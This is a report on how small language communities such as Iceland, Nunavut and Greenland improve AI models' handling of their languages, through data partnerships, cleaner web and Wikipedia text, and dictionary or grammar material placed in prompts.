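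Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The error-spotting test has only 200 sentences, so a score of about 70 has a margin of error of about six points either way. The test items also vary in quality. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked samples from most of the Icelandic tests. It found no severely flawed items in the gap-filling test, which human translators had adapted, but rated only 55 per cent of sampled items as fully valid in Miðeind's machine-translated science test, which is not in the table.

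GPT-5 could produce almost any Icelandic form on request, but it missed many errors in other people's sentences and scored below 50% on Icelandic culture and history. It dates from 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it, so current models probably score higher, though their remaining weaknesses are likely to be in the same areas.

### The compromise with the Writers' Union

Iceland's text collections needed literature, which makes up a small share of the limited Icelandic text available digitally. Authors and publishers worried about copying, lost sales and models that could imitate their style. The language programme and the Writers' Union of Iceland agreed on a compromise. Authors contribute book manuscripts, and the programme cuts them into fragments of about 500 words and adds these to the collection in random order. It leaves out the authors' names by default.

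An 80,000-word novel becomes about 160 fragments. Training on these fragments doesn't teach a model how one continues into the next, so it is unlikely to learn to recite the book. The ministry goes further, saying the method prevents both the recreation of substantial parts of a work and the imitation of named authors, but the paper reports no test of this. A model could still memorise a single fragment, or learn a famous novelist's style from quotations and reviews elsewhere on the web that name the author.

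The compromise does little harm for grammar, since the words that determine an Icelandic case ending are usually in the same sentence. But it loses longer structure, such as how a story develops over a chapter, and AI companies want longer text. OpenAI asked for "long-form writing or conversations rather than disconnected snippets" in its Data Partnerships announcement. Even so, the Icelandic method gave developers literary text that writers might otherwise have withheld, and other communities with nervous publishers could easily copy it.

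### The case for permissive licences

Iceland released everything from its programme under permissive licences such as CC BY, Apache and MIT, to get Icelandic into as many products as possible. These licences let anyone use the material for free, including in commercial products, on light conditions such as crediting the source. Some communities have instead written community licences that restrict who may use their data.

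The argument for openness is that a small language has little bargaining power. A company gains little from adding 350,000 speakers, most of whom also know English, and a licence that needs legal review may make it drop the idea. Permissive terms let a company add the language without negotiating. Meta did something close to this with Samrómur, Iceland's crowdsourced speech recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper on Meta's speech recogniser for over 1,600 languages, lists Samrómur among the existing open datasets used to train it.

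The drawback is that Iceland cannot use the same data to bargain later. A company that has already downloaded it has no further obligation to the country, and the state cannot remove the text from a trained model if it changes its mind. Some Icelanders now want a different policy. *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* (Arnþórsson, 2026) calls public data a national resource and argues that the state must build its own language model.

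Estonia had a similar dispute in 2025, after its government offered Meta nearly 4 billion words of Estonian for free. In ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*, the minister, Liisa Pakosta, defended the decision by arguing that Estonian would survive only if AI could use the language and understand the culture. But Arvi Tavast, director of the Estonian Language Institute, told ERR News that Meta would get the data on the same terms as everyone else, and that it was hard to tell who owned the data. The researcher Tanel Alumäe said in TalTech's *The capabilities of large language models have left linguists astounded* (2025) that the data had already been public. If so, Meta could have taken most of it without the deal. A community can still gain the company's attention from such a deal, as Iceland did with OpenAI's developers.

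### Meta's partner programme and Nunavut

Meta set a much lower threshold for its Language Technology Partner Program, which it announced in February 2025. It asked partners for at least 10 hours of transcribed speech, at least 200 written sentences, and sets of translated sentences. Two hundred sentences is perhaps 3,000 words, less than a millionth of what Iceland supplied. In return, Meta offered technical workshops and promised to release the resulting speech recognition and translation models openly. The government of Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada, agreed to share data in two Inuit languages, Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun.

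The first large result came nine months later, when Meta released its speech recognition models and the newly commissioned recordings under open licences. According to Meta's announcement, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the best version gets fewer than 10 in 100 characters wrong in 78 per cent of its languages. That is useful for searching an archive, but an error rate near 10 per cent could still put a mistake in almost every second five-letter word. Meta thanked partners who work on Faroese, Ladin, Sorbian and Ligurian, among others, but did not list Nunavut, so it is unclear what Nunavut's contribution has led to.

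Meta also invited the public to translate the sentences in a new translation benchmark, which started in seven languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that the benchmark existed in 275 languages by March 2026, but that volunteers had translated it completely into only 18. Sixteen of those translations came through Mozilla's Common Voice project and two through Meta's own open invitation. Meta paid commercial suppliers for the rest. This suggests that an open invitation attracts few volunteers unless an organisation that speakers already know supports it.

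The tools the programme has delivered are speech and translation models, so someone who finds a wrong verb ending in the Meta AI chatbot cannot assume that the programme's work will correct it.

Nunavut has an older partnership with Microsoft, which added Inuktitut to its Translator in January 2021. MultiLingual, a language-industry magazine, reported that speakers were concerned about whether anyone would keep improving it. A year later, Microsoft (2022) reported that it had updated the Inuktitut system and added an Inuinnaqtun one, which community members had helped build and test. In December 2024 it launched two synthetic Inuktitut voices, and the Government of Nunavut said that proficient speakers from the community had supplied the recordings. By January 2026, when it published *Giving every language a voice* (2026), Microsoft was also adapting open-weight models to Inuktitut, and the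 partners had built a store of translations that the community owns.

Five years of steady additions is more than most small languages get from a technology company. One likely reason is that Nunavut's government is also a Microsoft customer, and had installed Teams, the company's workplace software, on the computers of many of its more than 5,200 employees.

### Other agreements, 2024 to 2026

Wales followed Iceland in June 2024, when the Welsh Government (2024) announced a data partnership with OpenAI. The partners planned open archives of Welsh text that anyone could use to train models. The announcement does not commit OpenAI to a level of quality in its models' Welsh or a date for reaching it.

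Google took a different approach in Africa, where universities and community organisations led data collection for Google Research's *WAXAL*, an open speech dataset in 27 languages, with Google's guidance. Uganda's Makerere University covered nine of the languages. Local collection can leave skills as well as recordings in the country, but a speech dataset helps a chatbot only if a developer uses it.

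Anthropic's agreement with Iceland, announced in November 2025, mainly provides access to a product. Min (2025), in *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*, reports that teachers would use Claude for lesson planning, classroom materials and administrative work. Google joined the same national trial. According to *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* by ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, the trial covers about 300 teachers with Gemini and 260 with Claude, from October 2025 to April 2026. More than 500 teachers using a model for Icelandic lessons would notice many errors. A government negotiating such a trial could ask for a way to collect their corrections and send them to the developer in batches.

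### What the companies promised

The companies have promised little in return. Neither OpenAI nor the ministry mentions a payment to Iceland, a target for the quality of Icelandic or a commitment to maintain that quality in future models. OpenAI's general terms for data partners offered help with scanning and transcribing material, and confidentiality for those who wanted it. The main benefit OpenAI offered was that its models would understand the partner's subject better. Meta offered workshops and open models.

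The Icelandic partners would answer that having their language included in the model was their compensation. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, then head of Almannarómur, argued that building software locally was not enough and that Iceland had to "get our language into the software and applications people use every day". Children who hear English from every device will not switch to a separate Icelandic app just because the state has paid for one. On this view, a frontier model that is good at Icelandic is worth more to the country than a licence fee. Judging by the scores, Iceland now largely has such a model.

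Nothing obliges OpenAI to continue, which is the weakness of this approach. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (2026), Nina Teigland of the Norwegian Language Council raises this concern for the whole Nordic region. She argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a fairly small market for the large technology companies, whose interests do not always match those of the region.

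A community that still prefers to work with a frontier company could ask it to run the community's benchmark before each release, publish the score and name an employee to receive batches of errors. These commitments would require very little of the company. A company that has already built the benchmark into its testing, as OpenAI apparently did with Miðeind's, would have few grounds for refusing.

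### How far other communities can follow Iceland

Iceland has promoted its experience as an example for the world. *The Icelandic Approach* presents it as a "playbook" for other languages. In October 2026, a government-appointed group titled its 69 AI proposals *AI for Good – Iceland as a Model*, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland’s AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026). But few small language communities start from a similar position.

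Iceland's text archive is the hardest part of its approach for other language communities to copy. It contains four billion words, about 2,000 times as many as the South Sámi text collection, and has far fewer spelling errors. Finding 40 volunteers took about one in 9,000 Icelanders, but would take roughly one in ten South Sámi speakers. Icelandic also has a widely accepted written standard, so the volunteers could usually agree on what the edited answer should be. Few language communities have a head of state who can travel to California on their behalf.

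Money also matters, though perhaps less than the other advantages. The steering group that drafted Iceland's new language technology programme proposed at least 285 million krónur a year, or about two million US dollars, for core projects, maintenance, grants and management from 2024 to 2026. Canadian Heritage's *Inuktut Language Action Plan 2024-2028* grants Nunavut more, 20.4 million Canadian dollars over four years, for its language work as a whole. But that money must support Inuktut in every part of life, and no budget can quickly produce billions of words of new text.

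Iceland also benefited from acting early. The ministry describes Icelandic as a valuable test case on which OpenAI developed methods for languages with little data. OpenAI has less to learn from the next language to apply, even if the methods now work better.

Other language communities can use some of this approach. A small team can write a test with 200 or 300 items, like two of Miðeind's. Meta's partners for speech recognition included a council for Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy with no state of its own. Editing a model's answers takes a few dozen competent speakers, but it also requires a company willing to train on the results.

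The ministry concedes that the leading models may never support every language adequately, and it advises communities to begin with a realistic assessment of their people, money and texts. It also proposes that developers report a standard multilingual score, which would not require each community to negotiate its own deal. The score would reward a high average and penalise large differences between languages. Poor performance in Greenlandic would then lower a model's score even if its German were excellent, provided that the test included Greenlandic.

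## Cleaning up the web text that models learn from

A community can change what an AI company's next model learns without having an agreement with the company. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, so anyone who publishes a good page in a small language, or corrects a bad one, changes the text available for training. Iceland gave OpenAI a curated text collection, but a language association with a website and two good writers could start immediately, without the company's approval. The drawback is that automatic programs, rather than people at the company, sort these pages, and the programs make far more mistakes with small languages than with English.

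### From a web page to training data

AI companies say little about how they select web text. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version of the process, which produced a collection of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Each company's procedure will differ in detail, but most large collections go through similar steps.

First, a program crawls the web by following links from page to page and saving copies, so it is unlikely to find a page that nothing links to. Penedo and colleagues used 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, taken between the summer of 2013 and April 2024, and removed the layout to leave plain text.

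A language identifier then labels each document with its main language, based on short sequences of letters. GlotLID, the identifier they chose, has about 1,880 language labels. Pages in any other language either drop out or end up under the wrong label. A page with a short South Sámi story above a longer Norwegian translation will probably count as Norwegian. The identifier also gives each label a confidence score, and FineWeb2 drops documents that score below a threshold for that language:

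threshold = median score − standard deviation (but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9)

For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 produced the best model, although it removed almost 65 per cent of the documents labelled as Swahili.

Closely related languages are the hardest to separate. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identifiers, gives the example *Je to obrovský problém*, "It is a huge problem", which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. If one language is much larger than the other, even a low error rate is enough to swamp the smaller one. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in its larger neighbour. An identifier recognises 90 per cent of the small language's pages and mislabels only one in a thousand of the neighbour's:

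900 ÷ (900 + 10,000) ≈ 0.08

Penedo and colleagues found that, in some cases, more than 90 per cent of the documents labelled as a small language were actually in a larger related language. To fix this, they listed words that are common in the small language but rare in others, then removed documents containing none of them. Roughly a third of the languages they examined needed this treatment.

Identifiers also do much worse on ordinary web pages than on the clean text that developers usually test them on. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) worked with more than eighty volunteers, who marked which lines of Common Crawl pages were in their language. GlotLID averaged 68.6 on these lines and 96.5 on professionally translated sentences, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missed lines and wrongly included ones. Part of the gap may arise because the two tests cover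 different sets of languages. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did worse than GlotLID on a combined test of African languages, scoring 66.6 against 90.6.

### Duplicates and quality filters

FineWeb2 next removes near-copies, using a method called MinHash that compares the five-word sequences in two documents. Let s be the number of sequences the documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. With FineWeb2's settings, the chance that the method treats the documents as copies is:

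P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that two documents are matched as copies is about 5 per cent when their similarity is 0.5 and 99 per cent when it is 0.85. Deduplication keeps one document from each group of copies. This works well on a thousand encyclopaedia stubs that differ only in the name of a village, but it could also remove a school's worksheets if they share long instructions.

The quality filters then measure features such as how often lines repeat and how many end in punctuation. They also require each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. Since normal values vary by language, Penedo and colleagues calculated many of the limits from each language's Wikipedia. One rule sets each limit so that it would exclude exactly a tenth of the Wikipedia text. Some Wikipedia editions contained so much English that English words were among the most common, and the researchers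 had to correct for this. A bad edition can therefore do damage even if no model trains on it, because the filters use it as the standard for other pages.

None of these filters checks grammar. A machine-translated page usually has complete sentences, tidy punctuation and plenty of common words, so it is likely to pass. A forum post in dialect, with unusual spellings and no full stops, is more likely to be filtered out. Programs that detect machine translation could help, but *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) found that they often fail on languages and translation systems they were not trained on, particularly for low-resource languages.

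The resulting collections can be very poor. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, an older multilingual collection also built from Common Crawl. Only 42.2 per cent of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8 per cent appeared to be machine-translated, and 21.9 per cent were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. Much of it seems to come from low-quality English pages translated into many languages at once.

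Removing the bad pages may leave little text. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 per cent of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. In *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data*, Jones (2022) gathered 93,000 Greenlandic sentences from about 30 websites and found the resulting translation data too small and noisy to improve an existing translation model.

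### The loop through Wikipedia

Wikipedia makes up so much of the text in many small languages that its errors can compound. Someone who cannot write the language publishes a machine translation of an English article. Few speakers see it, and nobody corrects it. Developers then train the next generation of models on it, and another contributor uses one of those models to produce more articles with the same errors.

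Jacob Judah investigated this loop for *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine checked the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained such text.

The African figures are volunteers' estimates, but a later count suggests they are plausible. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 106 Swahili articles and flagged 41.5 per cent as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, which gives editors a machine-made draft to revise. For most European editions the figure was 7 per cent or less. Some of the flagged Swahili articles may be good, since an editor could have corrected the draft before publishing.

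Paid translation has added to the problem. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia's editors restricted a number of contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations introduced errors. Finding such errors requires editors who read the language.

### The Greenlandic, Inari Saami and Scots editions

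The Greenlandic edition had almost no such editors. According to Judah, Kenneth Wehr deleted nearly everything in it when he became its administrator, because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written most of the articles. Machine-translated text kept arriving, first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. The decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, notes that Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project, and one administrator alone could not protect the language from nonsense.

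The committee was probably right to close the edition, since an edition that nobody checks adds new errors to the loop. But Greenlandic writers lose a ready-made place to publish, and developers lose a source of links to other Greenlandic sites. The decision allows the remaining articles to move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions, where some of them could stay public.

Inari Saami, spoken in northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, but its edition is in much better condition. Judah reports that fluent speakers edit the articles and that Inari Saami-speaking schools use them in lessons. The edition belongs to a revitalisation project whose members care more about the quality of articles than the number. Children who look up a word there are also likely to find one that a competent speaker chose.

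Wikimedia Norge's *Quality boost for Northern Sami* (2024) describes how volunteers and hired professionals translated and proofread most of the Northern Sámi Wikipedia's menus and messages, which had been a mixture of English, Norwegian and Northern Sámi. They had to agree on terms for concepts such as "password-based authentication". Human readers viewed the site's pages more than two million times in 2023, so these terms have a good chance of spreading.

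People can fill a Wikipedia with bad text without any AI, as happened with the Scots edition. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of it. Many of the articles were essentially English with some words respelled or swapped for Scots ones. The teenager had contributed for years and become an administrator. Scots has far more speakers than Greenlandic, but a large number of speakers does not protect an edition if few of them edit it. In November 2026, the Scots edition had 34,043 articles and three administrators.

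A small language can still have a good Wikipedia edition. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) filtered foreign scripts and repeated text out of every non-English edition, then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much remained. The top tier included 113 of the languages with the least data. But the Yorùbá edition lost almost 60 per cent of its articles as exact duplicates, many of them containing only the word *Ìtọ́kasí*, "reference". The Cebuano edition, which bots had written almost entirely, lost about 80 per cent of its 6.1 million articles.

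### What bad pages do to a model

Few researchers have tested the common claim that such pages make models worse. Tatariya and colleagues trained pairs of very small models in 50 languages, one on a language's whole Wikipedia and the other on what remained after filtering. They tested how well each model sorted sentences by topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models trained on filtered text had learned from less of it. Models trained on random samples the same size as the filtered text did worse, so the filters had mostly removed text of little value. Filtering raised the Cebuano score by about 12 per cent.

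For Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, filtering instead lowered the score by 0.12. Its edition had only 13,000 articles, and filtering removed more than half of them. But when training started from a larger model that already knew other languages, the filtered Acehnese text raised the score by 0.08. A model learning its first language may need even repetitive text, while one that already knows other languages can do more with a small amount of good text. Frontier models already know many languages, so a community probably does them little harm by deleting bad articles.

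These tests measure little about grammar, because a sentence full of wrong word endings can still be recognisably about sport. The filters targeted repetition and foreign scripts, and could not recognise machine translation. Unlike chatbots, the models did not write text.

The Yiddish study comes closer to measuring the loop. Yiddish has many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic, which machine translation tends to replace with Germanic ones. Katz and colleagues found that these words made up 10.2 per cent of the words on pages by native writers and 3.6 per cent on machine-translated pages. They then had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, translate English into Yiddish. Hebrew and Aramaic words made up only 1.6 per cent of its content words, compared with 6.2 per cent in the original Yiddish versions of the same sentences. Llama often chose a Germanic word for "family" where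 a Yiddish writer would use *mishpokhe*, which comes from Hebrew.

Katz and colleagues suspect that the machine-translated pages are to blame, and they may well be right. But nobody outside Meta knows exactly which Yiddish pages Llama was trained on, and a model trained on a great deal of German and very little Yiddish might tend to use Germanic words anyway. The researchers also trained Llama further on 915 million words from books, newspapers and forums, which raised the share to 4.7 per cent. The added text clearly helped, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from better Yiddish and how much from having far more of it, because the new model received both.

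Some evidence suggests that machine-translated text does no harm. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reviews earlier studies in Arabic and Indian languages in which models pretrained on translated text did as well on later tasks as models pretrained on native text. But translation programs handle many of those languages fairly well, and a model can do well on such tasks while writing unnaturally. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) measured fluency directly in Norwegian and found that even a small amount of translated text made a model's answers less fluent, though it tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. Many of the Greenlandic translations were unintelligible, and a model seems unlikely to learn good Greenlandic from such text.

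There is strong evidence that much of the web text in small languages is machine translated, and suggestive evidence that models reproduce its patterns. None of these experiments traces a particular bad article into a model and back into Wikipedia, and it is still unknown how much worse the next model gets each time this cycle repeats.

### Getting good pages through

A community can improve its language's text on the web by removing bad pages, adding good ones and making the good ones easier for developers' programs to find. For a Wikipedia edition with few editors, removing bad pages may be the most urgent task. A volunteer can delete an unintelligible article much faster than they can rewrite it, and Tatariya and colleagues' findings suggest that a model loses little when such articles are removed.

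Wikipedia editors can also help crawlers find good text by adding links to well-written sites, which takes only a few minutes. To collect more Northern Sámi text, *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) started a crawl from the external links on the Sámi Wikipedia and followed further links wherever the language identifier GlotLID recognised the language. This made a Sámi newspaper or school that editors had cited easier to find than one that nobody had linked to.

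Web addresses can also help. Penedo and colleagues removed documents that contained none of a language's typical words, but made an exception for those whose address included the language's name or code. A site could therefore put the code in its addresses. It could also keep each language on a separate page, to reduce the risk that the identifier labels a bilingual page as the larger language. Both measures take very little work, though other developers' programs may not make the same exception for addresses.

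Speakers can also help to improve the identifiers. In a project run by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, volunteers chose a language, read pages that existing identifiers had assigned to it and highlighted the lines that were actually in that language. Anyone who annotated at least 100 documents could become a co-author. The 373,230 annotated lines, in 109 language varieties, are open, so developers can use them to choose or improve an identifier. But some volunteers ran out of pages because the existing tools had found so few in their language, so the first task for those languages is to publish more text.

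### Delay, confirmation and control

Corrections to web text reach models slowly. The FineWeb2 collection came out in June 2025, but its newest pages were from April 2024. It therefore could not include a correction made in May 2024, and any model trained on it would appear later still.

Correcting an existing page is less certain to work than adding a new one, because web archives keep old copies. If a volunteer corrects one word in a hundred, scattered through an article, the old and new versions share about 91 per cent of their five-word sequences. By the formula above, the deduplication program is almost certain to treat them as copies and keep only one, which may be the old version. If the volunteer corrects one word in ten, the overlap falls to about 42 per cent and the program will probably keep both, so the errors remain alongside the corrections. Wikimedia regularly publishes full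 copies of Wikipedia, and developers can avoid both problems by taking its text from a recent one.

Nobody tells a community whether a model has learned from its pages. The community can search for them in open collections of web text, though developers of closed models don't publish any. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 both before and after quality filtering, so a webmaster whose page is only in the version from before filtering knows that a filter removed it. If the page is in neither version, the crawler may have missed it or the language identifier may have mislabeled it.

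Communities that publish text also give up most practical control over it. Site owners can ask Common Crawl not to copy their pages, but they cannot take back what companies have already downloaded, as is also the case with Iceland's open collections. Communities that want to set conditions on use need a licence. Ivelt, a forum where Yiddish speakers chat informally, supplies more pages to the Yiddish part of mC4 than any other site. Katz and colleagues also used it, after removing usernames and shuffling the posts, because they found almost no other public source of everyday written Yiddish.

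## Supplying corrections in the prompt

Speakers can change what a closed model writes, without waiting for its owner to retrain it, by putting the correct forms in the prompt. Models can use new information in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. A teacher can paste ten dictionary entries above a question by hand, but a community with several thousand entries needs a program to select the relevant ones. This program is usually a small website or app that passes users' requests on to the model.

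### From a request to a corrected answer

In retrieval, the program compares each request with its stored entries and adds the best matches to the prompt before sending it to the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) built fairly typical prompts. Each had a short description of the language, two dictionary entries for every word of the sentence to be translated, three or five translated sentences and, where a grammar existed, two passages from it. They chose entries by the longest series of letters that appears in the same order in both the entry and the request. Another common method, BM25, ranks entries by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight.

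An error in Amis, an Indigenous language of Taiwan, is a good test case for a correction list. In *Learning-From-Mistakes Prompting for Indigenous Language Translation*, Liao, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 entries from a 1,000-word dictionary that did not include "blue". Their program substituted *satimolan* ("south"), the word it calculated to be closest in meaning, and the model translated "I like blue the most" as a sentence about the south. An Amis expert supplied the right word, *langdaway*. The expert also corrected the model's translation of "I like summer the most" to *O kaciherangan ko kaolahan ako*, which has a quite different structure.

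Suppose the community adds both corrections to a shared list, and someone again asks for a translation of "I like blue the most". The program finds the new entry for "blue" and the summer sentence, which has nearly the same wording as the request, and puts both in the prompt. The model then only has to swap one noun for another to get *O langdaway ko kaolahan ako*. The expert's translation differs only in adding *a cengel*, "colour". The dictionary entry alone would have corrected the noun but left the sentence structure wrong.

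### When the list has the word but not the form

The same method can fail in a language that adds many endings to its words. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (Court and Elsner, 2024) tested models on Southern Quechua sentences such as *Awasqay waliqa sumaqmi*, "The skirt that I knit is pretty". Suppose a community's list contains *wali*, "skirt". A program that looks up whole words won't match it to *waliqa*, which is *wali* with an ending that marks the topic. The model then has to guess, even though the correction is on the list.

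Matching by letters can find the entry. One simple score is:

similarity = 2 × letters shared in the same order ÷ total letters in both words

For *wali* and *waliqa* this gives 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, but *wasi*, "house", also scores 0.6 against *waliqa*. If the program accepts only close matches, it will miss words with longer endings, but accepting looser ones will bring in unrelated words, such as *wasi* when the sentence is about a skirt.

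A better solution is a parser that splits words into their parts, so that the program can look up *wali* and *-qa* separately. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) looked up parts of words in this way. Some parts are still ambiguous. For example, the *-y* in *awasqay* means "my", but elsewhere it marks a command or an infinitive. Where no parser exists, volunteers can list common inflected forms under each entry. They should also list regional variants, since Court and Elsner's program missed *yanuy*, "to cook", which their dictionary gave only as a variant of another verb.

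Translating into the small language is even harder. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) notes that once a model has the meanings of the words, it can usually build a sensible sentence in a large language because it is proficient in that language. When translating into the small language, it may have the right dictionary form but be unable to choose the right ending.

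### Retrieval failures and failures of understanding

When a model translates badly despite having dictionary entries in its prompt, either the prompt contained the wrong material or the model could not use it. To find out which, Court and Elsner had four models translate 50 Quechua sentences into Spanish. A program retrieved grammar lessons, similar sentences and translations of each part of each word for the prompts. The researchers then removed misleading word translations and grammar notes by hand and added ones that the program had missed, using only the same sources. The scores below measure how close each translation was in meaning to a correct one, with higher scores being better.

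| Model | No added material | Word parts, chosen by program | Word parts, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Better retrieval helped every model, but the models still made many mistakes with hand-picked material, so retrieval was only part of the problem. Choosing grammar lessons by hand changed the scores by at most 0.02 in either direction.

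GPT-4o scored best without added material. The harm from adding it may be smaller than it looks, because human raters gave the translations 108 out of 150 points without it and 102 with the program's word parts. They also noticed that, with added material, errors of grammar, coherence or style in GPT-4o's Spanish rose from 3 to 13 in the 50 sentences, as the structure of the Quechua started to show. Word lists can therefore cause the translated-sounding phrasing that many communities want to get rid of.

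All four models are now old, and current ones are better at Quechua. Added material helped most where the model was weakest, and that pattern is still a useful guide. For a language that frontier models already write fairly well, a short list of the words they get wrong is probably better than a whole dictionary.

### Showing a model its past mistakes

Liao and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from its own errors within a prompt. For each new sentence, their program found similar ones with existing correct translations and had GPT-3.5 translate those too. It then showed the model its attempts beside the correct versions and asked it to revise its draft of the new sentence.

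Each language had 350 reference sentences and 100 test sentences. The chrF++ metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter and word sequences it shares with a correct one. Southern Amis scored 3.9 with no help, 34.2 with ten similar sentences, 41.5 when the dictionary was added, and 43.5 with worked demonstrations as well. Adding past mistakes brought the score to 44.9, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs. Past mistakes raised the score by about two points in one variety of Tayal and lowered it slightly in another. Nearly all the improvement came from correct examples and dictionary entries, so a community can get most of the benefit by storing correct answers, without running the extra trial translations.

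A newer model can do more with a few corrections. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR* (2026), Hao, Amooie and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to correct a speech recogniser's transcripts of West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers. For each sentence, they gave the model the recogniser's five best guesses and up to ten past corrections. The share of wrong words fell from 13.5 to 8.9 per cent on public recordings, and from 21.1 to 13.8 per cent on recordings of unpublished sentences, which the model could not have seen in training. GPT-5.1 improved 55 per cent of the unpublished sentences and made 7.5 per cent worse. The past corrections brought only a moderate gain over using none, so much of the improvement came from the Frisian the model had learned in training.

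### Grammar books and example sentences

Many small languages have a grammar book but little other text. Tanzer and colleagues put material from a grammar of Kalamang, one such language from Indonesian Papua, into models' prompts. Google later gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire book. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Gemini scored 59.1 and a linguist who did the same translation task scored 57.0. The linguist did not speak Kalamang, so the scores do not compare Gemini with a fluent translator.

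A grammar book contains hundreds of translated examples as well as explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and tested each with Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are its chrF++ scores for translating from English into Kalamang:

| Material in the prompt | Score | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 0 |
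| Explanations only | 22.6 | 81,300 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Retrieved examples, five per word | 38.9 | 800 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher than its examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues found that this was about as much as expected from the extra Kalamang words in the explanations. A few well-chosen examples scored higher than the whole book with less than a hundredth of the text. In Guarani, which the model already knew somewhat, adding the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

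Later studies suggest that models can use grammatical explanations under favourable conditions. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages and gave GPT-5 their rules and vocabulary but no example translations. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules and words that a human language needs. Changing the word order made little difference. Translating into a language whose verbs agree with their subjects was much harder, and GPT-5 got no sentence entirely right in Hebrew script with vowel marks. Many small languages have far more verb endings than these invented ones.

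Models translate better when the prompt explains how grammar rules apply to the sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), Pei, Liu and colleagues tested this on Xibe, spoken in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant rules, while another used the same rules to explain the sentence phrase by phrase. For Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, the second prompt raised an AI judge's rating of translations from Chintang into English from 43 to 65 out of 100. The gain for Xibe was under four points. The explanations came from sentences that experts had already annotated, and no community can annotate every sentence a user might type.

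A community with a grammar book should therefore start by extracting its example sentences. A new ruling by a language council, such as the one on South Sámi negation, should also come with examples, because a rule followed by five sentences that use it is more likely to work than the rule alone.

### Up to a thousand examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,000 translated sentences in each prompt for ten languages, including Tamazight, a Berber language of North Africa. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average chrF++ score for translation from English rose from 34.4 with five random examples to 41.7 with 1,000. But 50 examples chosen by BM25 gave a score of 40.3, about the same as 250 random ones. For Tamazight, going from 50 chosen examples to 1,000 raised the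 score by less than two points, from 36.4 to 38.3.

The kind of text also mattered. When Lu and colleagues tested the models on Wikipedia text, adding more Bible verses soon stopped helping or made the translations worse. This is a problem for languages in which the Bible is the main translated text.

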